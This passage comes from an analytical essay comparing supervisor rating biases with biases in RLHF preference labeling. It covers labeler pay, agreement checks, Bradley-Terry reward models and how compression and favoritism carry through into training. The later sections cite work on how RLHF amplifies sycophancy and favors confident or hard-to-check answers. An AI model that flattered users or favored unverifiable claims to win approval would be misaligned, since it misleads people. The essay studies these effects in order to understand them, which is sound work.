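Marchegiani and colleagues explain this by loss aversion. People compare what they get with what they expected, and disappointments affect them more than equally large pleasant surprises. Under the severe contract, working is a gamble that usually fails, while skipping the task has a certain result. Under the lenient contract, working guarantees the reward and skipping is the gamble. If disappointments count twice as much as pleasant surprises, either gamble is worth about €1.06 less than its average payout. Leaving effort aside, working is then worth €0.26 more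 than skipping under the severe contract and €2.38 more under the lenient one.

Regret would produce the same pattern, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. People who work under the severe contract and get nothing will wish they had skipped the task, while people who work under the lenient contract always receive their reward.

The result gives firms a reason to accept the safety margin in Golman and Bhatia's model, in which supervisors err toward generosity because they consider underrating worse than overrating. But with no fixed payment, the lenient contract would cost an employer about €9.80 for each person who did the work, compared with €6.60 for the fair contract, because it also pays most of those who didn't. The severe contract would cost only €1.32, although a real employer who cheated four in five workers would soon lose them. The error rates in these contracts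 are also much higher than those most employees are likely to face.

The experiment also doesn't fully explain what Bol found. Lenient errors were less harmful than severe ones, but fewer people worked under the lenient contract than under the fair one. If generosity improves performance in real firms, there must be another reason. One possibility is gratitude, which workers are unlikely to feel toward a computer. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, workers gave more money to human supervisors who had overrated them.

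### Generous raters or better managers?

Another possibility is that generous raters are better managers. Frederiksen and colleagues think this explains much of the wide variation between supervisors at the Scandinavian service firm, which employed about 13,000 people.

Frederiksen and colleagues estimate that one year under a supervisor who rates generously (at the 90th percentile) instead of one who rates strictly (at the 10th) was worth 6 to 12% of a year's salary to an employee over the rest of a career. Part of this came from higher pay that persisted after the employee changed supervisors, and part from a better chance of promotion. The estimate assumes that the employee stays for another 20 years. The lower figure assumes that the direct effect on pay disappears after four years, and the higher one that it never does.

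High raters' teams also did better on measures that the supervisors did not control, which suggests that leniency alone does not explain these gains. The table compares supervisors who differ by one standard deviation in generosity.

| Outcome | Difference for the more generous supervisor |
|---|---|
| Branch's rank among similar branches | Just under one place higher in a typical group of 17 |
| Growth of an employee's client portfolio | About 1 percentage point higher per year |
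| Supervisor's own earnings | About 2% higher |
| Supervisor's own chance of a 4 or 5 rating | About 6 percentage points higher |

The portfolio result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. It covers only some client-facing staff in 2014 and 2015, while the branch rankings cover 2007 to 2010. Employees with generous supervisors were also slightly more satisfied with them, and their pay depended more strongly on their ratings.

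Attributing these results to management skill depends on a model. In the model, a lenient supervisor adds a fixed amount to every rating, which doesn't affect how hard anyone works. A good manager makes it easier for employees to put in effort, so they work harder and earn higher ratings. If the model is right, leniency can't explain why generous supervisors' teams perform better.

But Bol's results cast doubt on that assumption because they suggest that leniency itself may motivate people. Frederiksen and colleagues acknowledge that a lenient supervisor might create a "warm glow" that makes a team more productive, and that leniency could increase effort if bonuses depend on reaching a threshold. Suppose a bonus requires a 4, and an employee can earn at most a 3 from a strict supervisor. A lenient supervisor who adds a point gives that employee a reason to work for the bonus.

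Good results could also cause generous ratings. A branch with good customers may perform well and lead its supervisor to rate everyone highly. The firm compared each branch with similar ones, which reduces this problem, but the data covered too few years to test whether the same branch did better under a more generous supervisor.

The supervisors' own pay is weaker evidence of skill. The model assumes that the firm doesn't base supervisors' pay on the ratings they give, but Grabner and colleagues point out that high ratings for a team can make its supervisor look good. A supervisor who feels no sympathy for subordinates and doesn't fear conflict might therefore still inflate ratings, and earn more as a result.

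Frederiksen and colleagues make a good case that generosity at this firm was more than harmless noise or favoritism, but they can't tell how much of the better performance came from skill and how much from leniency. Both explanations are reasons for a firm to be cautious about a remedy. The researchers warn that rules forcing supervisors to give similar ratings could interfere with how good managers run their teams.

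### Forced distributions

Under a forced distribution, a supervisor must place fixed shares of the team in each category. General Electric's well-known version required 20% top performers, 70% average performers and 10% poor performers. Under accuracy pay, supervisors can still inflate ratings if they accept lower pay, but a forced distribution removes that option. If every team has the same distribution, no supervisor can be more lenient than another, and none can give the whole team the same grade.

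The drawback of a forced curve is that small teams differ in ability, even if the firm assigns people to them at random. In about 35% of teams of ten, nobody would be among the weakest 10% of the company's staff, but the supervisor would still have to rate someone a poor performer. In about 26%, at least two people would be among the weakest 10%, but only one would get that rating. The errors are larger if good managers improve their whole teams, because the curve then hides the improvement.

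Forced distributions can still make people work harder. In an experiment by Berger, Harbring and Sliwka (2013), *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, supervisors rated workers whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Productivity was 6 to 12% higher when supervisors had to differentiate their grades. The benefit was less clear among participants who had already worked under unrestricted ratings. That is a concern for firms, because employees are usually used to the old system when a firm introduces a new one. When workers could sabotage each other, the forced distribution reduced performance.

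Competition can also do harm without sabotage. *Forced distribution rating systems and team collaboration* (Loberg, Nüesch and Foege, 2021) reports three experiments with 20 groups each. In every group, a supervisor divided a bonus pool among three employees in each of ten rounds. Half of the supervisors could divide the money as they wished. The others had to give two thirds to one employee, one third to another and nothing to the last.

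| Task | Supervisor free to choose | Forced distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cards alone, average time | 314 seconds | 274 seconds |
| Sorting cards as a team, average time | 395 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Answering questions with shared information, average error | 8.1% | 20.6% |

The forced distribution made people about 13% faster when they worked alone, with no increase in mistakes, but about 19% slower when they had to work together on the same cards.

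The third task shows more directly how competition affects cooperation. Employees had to work out figures such as the population of Brazil, and each had one piece of information that the others needed. They could share it in a chatroom that the supervisor couldn't see, so sharing helped competitors and earned no credit. Under the forced distribution, employees wrote 40 words per round instead of 63, and made 5.2 task-relevant statements instead of 8.2. The amount of casual conversation did not clearly change.

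Employees in the two collaborative tasks also considered the forced bonuses less fair, while those working alone showed no clear difference. In the team card task, supervisors had no separate measure of each person's performance, and 58% of the bonuses they gave when free to choose were exactly a third of the pool. A careful judge who can't tell people apart should rate them the same, even though this looks like centrality. A forced distribution then creates differences without evidence for them, so employees had some reason to consider it less fair.

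Two features of the experiments limit how far these results apply to companies. Leaving one person in three with nothing is much harsher than General Electric's curve. The bonus pool was also the same size in both conditions, so supervisors could not be lenient to everyone. The experiments therefore show the effect of forbidding equal ratings, not of only limiting generosity. The conglomerate that capped its average subjective rating limited generosity without requiring anyone to receive a low rating.

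Neither limit prevents favoritism. A forced distribution fixes how many people receive each grade, but supervisors decide who gets which. At the Taiwanese car dealership, supervisors had to follow one and still gave higher ratings to people they had worked with for longer.

### Calibration committees

A calibration committee reviews supervisors' ratings before they become final. Grabner and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which more than half of firms used one. Unlike a fixed curve, a committee can let a strong team keep its high ratings if the supervisor makes a convincing case.

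*The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* (Demeré, Sedatole and Woods, 2019) studied such committees at a large multinational company. Strategic Finance's *Employee appraisals and the calibration process* explains how they worked. Supervisors submitted initial ratings, and the company grouped employees in similar jobs into bonus pools. For each pool, a committee, usually of managers one level above the supervisors, agreed on what performance each grade required. It then reviewed every rating and changed those it considered too high or too low. The supervisors could then give employees the final results.

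The committees changed a quarter of the ratings. Reductions were more common and larger than increases. Committees tended to lower ratings given by generous supervisors and raise those given by strict ones, which made ratings more consistent across supervisors and reduced leniency.

According to *Employee performance evaluations can be improved with calibration committees*, a news release about the study, employees saw the process as fair, but centrality increased. In Emory Business' *Performance ratings* (2018), Sedatole answers "yes and no" to the question of whether the committees work.

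Committees could reduce leniency and increase centrality at the same time. Suppose a generous supervisor rates three people 5, 4 and 3, while a strict one rates an equally good team 4, 3 and 2. If the committee lowers the 5 to a 4 and raises the 2 to a 3, the gap between the teams' averages falls from one point to a third of a point. But two people on each team now have the same rating despite performing differently. Lowering all three of the generous supervisor's ratings by a point would remove the gap and keep the differences within each team. To do that, the committee would have to recognize that the supervisor rated the whole team too generously, not just one person.

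Bol's results suggest that this could harm performance, because the committees reduced leniency, which went with better later performance, and increased centrality, which went with less improvement. More consistent ratings are still valuable for deciding promotions and bonuses across teams, and they keep employees from losing out because their boss is strict. But a committee that treats every supervisor who gives above-average ratings as lenient makes the same mistake as a forced curve if some of those supervisors are better managers. Independent evidence about the teams' work would help the committee tell lenient supervisors from better managers.

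Committees can also change supervisors' incentives. Grabner and colleagues studied 952 supervisors at an international professional services firm between 2010 and 2012. The firm's committees decided ratings and promotions for both the supervisors and their subordinates. Supervisors who appeared to inflate ratings received lower ratings themselves, and those who distinguished more between subordinates were more likely to be promoted. Follow-up interviews with the firm's partners supported this interpretation.

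Such a committee raises *p*, the penalty for bias in the formula *b* = *ηt*/*p*, much as accuracy pay did in the MTurk experiment. The penalty can curb bias only if supervisors know about it, and the result concerns their careers, so it doesn't show whether their later ratings became more accurate. A committee may also mistake deserved praise for inflation, and a supervisor with an excellent team would then have to choose between reporting honestly and getting a good rating of their own.

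The firm in this study penalized apparent inflation, while at the Scandinavian firm generous raters earned more and received better ratings. The two findings are compatible if the first firm identified ratings higher than the work deserved and the second rewarded managers whose teams really were better. The firms may also have differed in how closely they examined ratings, since a supervisor can gain by making a team look good if nobody checks.

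The effect of calibration also depends on who sits on the committee. In *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings*, Bol, de Aguiar and Lill (2019) studied committees of supervisors at the same level. They emphasize a conflict of interest, since members have to correct inflated ratings but want to defend the ones they gave. Influential supervisors and those with allies on the committee were better at protecting their subordinates from reductions. Calibration can therefore make ratings depend less on how generous supervisors are and more on how influential they are. Higher-level managers have less reason to protect particular ratings, but they usually know less about the employees' work.

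### Several raters

A firm can collect several supervisors' opinions from the start instead of having a committee correct one. This reduces the effect of any one supervisor's generosity. In the first section's example, where half of the supervisors added twenty points and the firm couldn't tell which half, the ratings had an R² of about 0.19. If the firm averaged the ratings of two randomly chosen supervisors who saw the same evidence, R² would rise to about 0.29. With four supervisors, it would be about 0.40. In either case, the ratings would still be ten points too high on average.

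Raters who have seen different parts of someone's work can contribute more information, but averaging their ratings wastes some of it. Suppose four careful supervisors each see an independent signal of 60 for the same worker. With the numbers used earlier, each discounts for luck and gives a rating of 56.4, which is therefore also the average. But four high signals are much less likely to be luck than one, so together they support an estimate of 58.8. To reach that estimate, the firm must either have the supervisors share what they saw before settling on a rating or undo the extra discount itself.

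People seem able to do this, at least in the laboratory. *Multirater Performance Evaluations and Incentives* (Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner, 2025) compared ratings by individual supervisors with ratings by groups. The groups' ratings were more precise, and the study found evidence that this was because group members combined their information accurately. When employees' pay depended on the ratings, performance also tended to be higher under group evaluation. That fits the standard argument about incentives, since more precise ratings make good work more likely to be rewarded.

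A company may have difficulty finding several people who know an employee's work well. Extra raters who have seen little of it can offer only a secondhand opinion, often from the supervisor they are supposed to check. But employees find it harder to court several evaluators than one, and hiding the evaluator's identity had a similar advantage in the Chinese civil service experiment.

*Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* examines peer evaluations in which employees propose how to divide a shared bonus pool. Colleagues often know the work best, so their proposals can reveal who contributed little, which a manager may not have seen. But each employee also has a reason to distort the proposal, because a larger share for a colleague leaves less for everyone else. An impartial manager could decide how much weight to give the proposals, but the result would then depend again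 on one person's judgment.

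## Do people who label preference data share the supervisor's incentives?

Paid labelers have little reason to be lenient. They have no relationship with the model, nobody's bonus depends on their verdicts, and the model can't retaliate. But they share two of the supervisor's other incentives, both of which encourage guessing. Careful judgment takes time, and their employer may check their verdicts against someone else's.

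### Who labels and what they earn

In 2022, Anthropic hired labelers mainly on MTurk and later on the freelancing site Upwork, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). For its Claude 3 and Claude 4 models, it worked with companies that recruit and manage labelers. Google also relies on contractors, and The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that as many as 12,000 people work on its AI through seven to ten firms.

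Developers also pay for expertise. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains why. A computer can test whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore pay professionals to define good work and often to grade the models' attempts. One supplier, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes this better-paid workforce as professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

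Pay varies widely. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance at $300 on the highest-paying platform and $24 on the lowest-paying.

Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) helped produce the survey, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to answer it.

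Users also provide preference data, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button under an answer. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this feedback informs the reward model in the next round of training. Users aren't paid for it and don't have to explain their clicks.

### How employers check the work

An employer usually can't compare a preference label with a correct answer, because reasonable people may prefer different answers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers can instead measure how often labelers agree with each other or with "gold" labels from the developer's own staff, and can drop labelers who give too many unexpected answers.

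Recent projects have used several kinds of check:

- *StoryAlign* (2026) employed English students to rate stories for a reward model. After every 50 groups of stories, the researchers reviewed a random sample of the ratings.
- *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid workers $12 an hour to label interview quotes. It accepted only people with approval ratings of at least 95% on earlier jobs, and gave them test questions on which previous labelers had strongly agreed.
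- *CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid people in Ukraine 26 cents to judge whether two news stories were similar. If the majority disagreed with them, they got 15 cents, provided they had written valid comments.
- Mercor required one copywriter to install monitoring software, and other workers further down the line reviewed what her team produced.

OpenAI selected some of its early labelers for agreement, while Anthropic's 2022 project chose the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement.

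### Which of the supervisor's motives do labelers share?

| Supervisor's motive | Crowd worker | Hired expert | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the one rated | Little | Little | Unclear |
| Fear of retaliation | Only from the employer | Only from the employer | No |
| Having to justify a low rating | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Costly information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being checked against another opinion | Often | Often | No |

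The formula *b* = *ηt*/*p* predicts that a labeler won't be lenient toward a model, because she has little sympathy for it (*η*) and her judgment doesn't affect its pay (*t*). This fits the MTurk experiment, where ratings without a bonus were nearly accurate on average. Labelers may care about the people who will later read the model's answers, but that gives them a reason to be careful rather than lenient.

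A model also can't dispute a low rating or retaliate. Labelers have more to fear from their employers. Most of the workers in 凤凰网's report asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. The copywriter, whom the report calls Katya, started a project that stopped after two days, and a manager then canceled it. She accepted the next offer at once and worked until she had to sleep. Someone who does a supervisor's task with a subordinate's worries has a reason to give whatever verdicts her employer seems to want. Katya never learned whose model she was training, which may have made the client's wishes harder to guess, much as hiding the evaluator's identity made influence activities less useful in the Chinese civil service.

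School principals had to document low ratings but not high ones. A labeler who chooses between two answers always rejects one, so having to explain the choice doesn't favor generosity. But it may favor conventional verdicts. In *CrossNews-UA*, people who disagreed with the majority needed valid comments to earn even a reduced payment.

Careful judgment takes time and effort for labelers, as it does for supervisors. Some employers in the US survey set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given such estimates thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked labelers to reflect on how their own identities and memories affected their judgments, and some responded by doing less. The researchers interpreted this as a decision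 to save effort, not a misunderstanding.

Lack of time made principals more likely to give good ratings, but a labeler without time to read both answers can pick either one. This produces noise, or a bias toward whichever answer looks better at a glance.

Unlike supervisors, users rate a service they have just received. A user knows better than any labeler what she wanted, but she may not know whether the answer is correct, since she might not have asked if she did. Nobody pays her for the effort of checking. Her approval is therefore better evidence that the answer pleased her than that it was right. She may feel goodwill toward the chatbot, but she has no reason to guess how other people would rate the answer.

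### When pay depends on matching someone else

A supervisor whose ratings are checked has a reason to guess what management saw. A labeler whose pay depends on matching a reference answer or the majority has the same incentive to guess. Suppose she earns 20 cents if most other labelers make the same choice and nothing otherwise. She prefers answer A because it is more accurate, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that most of the others will choose the longer answer B. Choosing A earns her 6 cents on average, and choosing B earns 14. If she chooses B, the company learns nothing about the inaccuracy she noticed.

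A labeler's incentive to agree with other labelers does little harm when one answer is clearly better. Her own careful judgment is then her best guide to what they will choose, so checking her labels against theirs rewards her for reading both answers. The incentive distorts her verdict mainly when the answers are close or when she has noticed something the others will miss.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that even small distortions can grow. In its example, each person's impression of an essay's quality is a number with an average of zero. Half of its variation comes from something everyone perceives and half from personal error. People then report only "high" or "low", and earn a reward if their report matches one other person's.

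Suppose the employer tells everyone to report "high" for anything above 0.1. A labeler whose impression is 0.11 should report "high", but a careful judge would discount that impression by half and guess that the other person's is 0.055. She therefore puts the chance that the other person will report "high" at 48%, and she earns more on average by reporting "low". Once people just above the bar do this, the effective bar rises to perhaps 0.13, then to 0.16, and eventually everyone reports "low" whatever they think of the essay. A bar that starts below the average falls instead, until everyone reports "high". Ratings can therefore become uniformly harsh or generous even if nobody has any feelings about the person being rated.

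Some payment schemes resist this drift. A scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh subtracts an amount based on how often people give each verdict on other tasks, so those who always say "low" gain nothing. Frongillo and colleagues find that informative reports can be stable under this scheme, but often at only one threshold, which the employer can't choose.

The experimental evidence comes from an artificial game in which Gao, Mao and colleagues paid MTurk workers based on how their reports compared with other players' reports (*Trick or Treat*). According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), the players quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more, while players without this incentive were more honest.

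*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) gives two reasons for caution. Reporting honestly took almost no effort in the game, and nobody told the players that honest reporting could also be profitable if everyone did it. In real labeling, careful work takes effort, and a check that gets people to read may be worthwhile even if it causes some conformity. Labelers who can't see each other's answers would also find it harder to coordinate.

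Agreement rates from real projects don't settle the question. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 76% agreement among the OpenAI labelers selected for agreement and 63% among Anthropic's. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Neither group had converged on a single automatic answer, but OpenAI's selection may have found more careful people, or people with more conventional tastes.

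### Telling care from a coin flip

In the model of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a labeler either judges a pair of answers carefully or flips a coin. Call the share of pairs she judges carefully *q*. If an expert labels some of the same pairs, the two will agree at the rate

agreement = (1 + *gq*) / 2

where *g* measures how far careful judges agree beyond chance. It is 0 if they agree half the time and 1 if they always agree.

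The company wants to know *q*, but observes only the agreement rate. A rate of 63% fits a labeler who judges every pair carefully but often has different tastes from the expert (*q* = 1, *g* = 0.26). It also fits a labeler who flips a coin for half of the pairs, if careful judges agree with the expert 76% of the time (*q* = 0.5, *g* = 0.52).

Carelessness is hardest to detect when people are evenly split between two answers, because even a careful labeler's choice is then as unpredictable as a coin flip. Liu and colleagues calculated how many of a labeler's labels an ideal expert, who knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer, would have to inspect to judge the labeler's care reasonably well. The expert needed 100 to 500 labels on three real datasets and far fewer on a fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. A labeler might produce 1,000 labels a week, so a company that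 could afford such checks could have the experts do the labeling instead, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

Their alternative is to show the labeler some of the same pairs twice. A careful labeler should usually make the same choice again, even if her tastes are unusual, while someone choosing at random would match only half the time. The table applies their formulas to a company that wants to distinguish a labeler who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with roughly a 10% risk of mistaking either for the other. The match rates are illustrative.

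| What the company compares | Matches if always careful | Matches if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler with expert | 68% | 64.4% | About 1,100 |
| Labeler with herself, clear preferences | 99% | 89.2% | About 35 |
| Labeler with herself, uncertain preferences | 80% | 74% | About 320 |

The first row needs more checks than the ideal expert does because it uses only whether the two labels match.

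Repeated pairs have a large advantage, but it depends on how consistent a careful labeler would be. If the company wrongly assumes 99% consistency, it will mistake a careful labeler with uncertain preferences for someone who flips a coin on about two pairs in five.

A more serious weakness is that a labeler can be consistent without being careful. One who always picks the longer answer will choose the same answer every time a pair is repeated, without reading either one. The model assumes that careless labels are random, which rules out this kind of labeler. An expert might notice the pattern, so repeated pairs can't fully replace outside checks.

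### All-or-nothing bonuses and linear pay

Liu and colleagues compare two ways to base pay on these checks. An all-or-nothing contract pays a fixed bonus if, say, at least 90 of 100 repeated pairs match. A linear contract pays a little more for every match. The ideal is what the company would gain if it could observe the labeler's care directly.

Both contracts fall short of the ideal because luck affects the results. Labelers dislike unpredictable pay, so the company has to compensate them for it. Under the linear contract, good and bad luck largely average out over many checks. Under the bonus contract, a labeler near the threshold can lose the whole bonus because of one unlucky mismatch. She therefore aims somewhat above the threshold but still sometimes misses it.

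Under linear pay, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks, and no contract can shrink it faster. Under an all-or-nothing bonus, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*). At these rates, increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its earlier size under linear pay, but only to about 44% under the bonus. Making each check more informative also helps more under linear pay.

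An earlier result by Frick and colleagues favored all-or-nothing bonuses, whose shortfall shrank exponentially. That result assumes people choose from a few fixed levels of effort, such as careful or careless, which are easy to tell apart with enough checks. But a labeler can be careful on any share of the pairs, so the company has to distinguish someone who is careful on 95% of them from someone who is careful on 96%.

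The rates describe how quickly each contract improves as the number of checks grows, so they don't establish which is better with only a few checks. If labelers were indifferent to risk, linear pay would reach the ideal with any number of checks. These results come from mathematical analysis and simulations, which can't confirm that real labelers would respond as the model predicts.

### When labelers have no stable opinion

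Better pay can motivate people to read carefully, but it can't give them an opinion they don't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels don't reflect real preferences. They examined two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange ("Hello", answered with a friendly greeting) 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one person rated the harm of two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor as 100 and 0.

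These are extreme cases, but smaller inconsistencies were common. When the same person scored two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness probably doesn't explain all of them. Demographic and psychological traits predicted little of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

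In PluriHarms, removing the least consistent labelers flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing people whose ratings were merely noisy would hardly change the average, but the less consistent labelers were also more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues write that removing them shifted average ratings by over 13 points, although their detailed analysis gives 13.2 points as the gap between the more and less consistent halves. If the halves are equally large, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

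It is unclear which verdicts were better. Someone who rates every prompt close to 100 has little room to give two scores 15 points apart, so severe raters may look consistent partly because of how the study measures consistency. A severe labeler who hardly distinguishes between prompts could pass the test, much as a supervisor who gives everyone the same grade would count as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent labelers would improve a reward model. Still, the 18.6% figure shows that a routine decision about whose labels to keep can change a dataset's verdicts on safety.

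### Can working conditions bias everyone at once?

Labelers who work under the same conditions might also shift their preferences in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged stress or exposure to disturbing material changes which answers people prefer. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The share of all labels favoring that kind of answer then rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

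A large workforce can also provide less independent information than its size suggests. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and shared conditions create a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. This correlation makes the shift harder to measure, though it doesn't make it larger.

The arithmetic is correct, but the numbers are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data showing that stress changes preference labels. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mostly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. Strain could affect preference data if these people also label preferences, or if preference labelers compare answers written for users in crisis.

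A more specific hypothesis is that stressed labelers prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support and unconditional validation. If so, this preference should grow as a labeler sees more distressing material. Testing this would require a company's records of what each labeler saw and when. It would count against the hypothesis if labelers' preferences stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics and instructions.

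## Which biases survive when the label is a comparison?

A labeler who has to choose the better of two answers can't be generous to both, so comparisons remove most leniency. They don't remove favoritism, and they turn centrality into a problem that developers can partly correct. Both effects follow from how reward models convert choices into scores. The protection is weaker when some answers are harder to check than others, and it disappears when labelers give marks or approval clicks instead of comparing.

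### How choices become scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the Bradley-Terry model puts the chance that a labeler prefers answer 1 at

P(answer 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

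Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances fit the labelers' choices as closely as possible. Labelers never have to put a number on an answer, because the reward model only needs to rank pairs correctly, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that using the formula doesn't require believing that human values are a single number.

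### What cancels and what stays

Suppose a labeler forms an impression of each answer before she chooses:

felt score = *c* + *k* × quality + *b* × feature

Here *c* is her leniency, which she adds to everything. The factor *k* is 1 if she perceives quality differences at full size and less than 1 if she compresses them. "Feature" is 1 if the answer has some quality-irrelevant property she likes, such as a confident tone, and 0 otherwise, so *b* measures her favoritism. When she compares two answers, only the difference between their felt scores matters:

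lead of answer 1 = *k* × (quality₁ − quality₂) + *b* × (feature₁ − feature₂)

The constant *c* has dropped out. The table shows what happens when answer 1 is better by one unit of quality.

| Labeler | Lead of the better answer | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 | 73% |
| Adds 3 points to every answer | 1 | 73% |
| Halves quality differences | 0.5 | 62% |
| Gives the worse answer a bonus of 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

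Comparisons remove leniency, but they also remove information about the overall level of quality. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant. If two answers both recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, the labeler picks the less dangerous one, and her label looks the same as if she had chosen between two good answers. Rankings of employees have the same limitation.

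Favoritism survives, and collecting more labels doesn't remove it. If all labelers share the bonus of 1.5, a million labels will only give a more precise estimate of how often the worse answer wins, which is 62% of the time. But the bonus affects the comparison only when one answer has the feature and the other doesn't. Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. A developer could keep labelers' preference for confidence out of the labels by always pairing equally confident answers, but the labels would then provide no evidence about how the reward model should score confidence.

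A supervisor usually favors a person, whereas *b* is a liking for something in the answer. If both answers in a pair come from the same AI model, any liking for that model cancels out, as leniency does.

Labelers' tastes also differ, and opposite tastes partly offset each other. Suppose the better answer leads by 1 on quality, but half of the labelers give the worse answer a bonus of 1.5 for its confident tone and the other half subtract 1.5 for it. The better answer wins 38% of the time with the first half and 92% with the second, or 65% overall. The reward model then learns a gap of about 0.6 instead of 1, so the conflicting tastes have the same effect as compression. A subordinate with one hostile boss doesn't benefit from this offsetting, because nobody averages the boss's opinion with anyone else's.

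### Compression and training pressure

Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized version of RLHF in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*β* × score) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. *β* measures how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. Because *β* and the score appear only as a product, halving every score has the same effect as halving *β*.

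Labelers who compress all differences equally therefore only weaken training, and the developer can compensate by raising *β*. The developer can then test the trained model and adjust *β* again, whereas a firm that raises bonuses to offset compressed ratings has to guess how much is enough.

This works only if the labelers compress everything to the same degree. The next table assumes that a model starts out equally likely to give a poor, a good or an excellent answer, whose true qualities are 0, 2 and 4.

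| Labelers | Scores learned | *β* | Poor | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Halve all differences | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| Halve all differences | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| Compress only the top | 0, 2, 2.5 | 1 | 4.9% | 35.9% | 59.2% |
| Compress only the top | 0, 2, 2.5 | 2 | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% |

Doubling *β* completely undoes the uniform compression. If labelers can't reliably tell good answers from excellent ones, the main effect of doubling *β* is to eliminate poor answers, which were already rare. Restoring the original balance between good and excellent answers would require quadrupling *β*.

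Extra pressure also amplifies favoritism. If labelers halve quality differences but still add the full 0.75 for confidence, a less confident answer with a quality lead of 1 beats a confident one 44% of the time, down from 56% without the halving. Raising *β* makes the worse answer even more common, much as a larger pay bonus increases a favored employee's undeserved gain.

Carelessness compresses large differences the most. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a careless labeler chooses at random. If labelers do this for half of the pairs, an answer with a lead of 1 wins 62% of the time, about the same as if they had halved the lead. But an answer with a lead of 4 wins only 74% of the time, compared with 88% if they had halved the lead. The win rate can't exceed 75%, however large the lead. A disastrous answer may then look only somewhat worse than a mediocre one. Liu and colleagues cite several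 studies that found noise rates above 20% in preference datasets, so this kind of compression is probably common.

### An advantage for answers that are hard to check

Leniency cancels only if the labeler is equally lenient toward both answers. In Golman and Bhatia's model, supervisors add a safety margin that grows with their uncertainty. If labelers did the same, they would add a larger margin to an answer they found harder to check, such as one that cites obscure sources.

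In Golman and Bhatia's example, the margin was 5.1 points. Doubling the standard deviation of the error from 6 to 12 raises it to about 7.1. The harder-to-check answers would therefore gain 2 points on average.

That gain varies from pair to pair. A careful judge also discounts a noisier signal more heavily, which hurts an answer that looks good and helps one that looks bad. The table combines this discount with the safety margin for two answers that make the same impression.

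| Impression of both answers | Rating if easy to check | Rating if hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 48.7 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| 60 | 61.5 | 60.2 |

The answer that is harder to check wins if both look average or poor, and loses if both look better than about 56. So the model doesn't predict that labelers will always favor impressive claims they can't verify.

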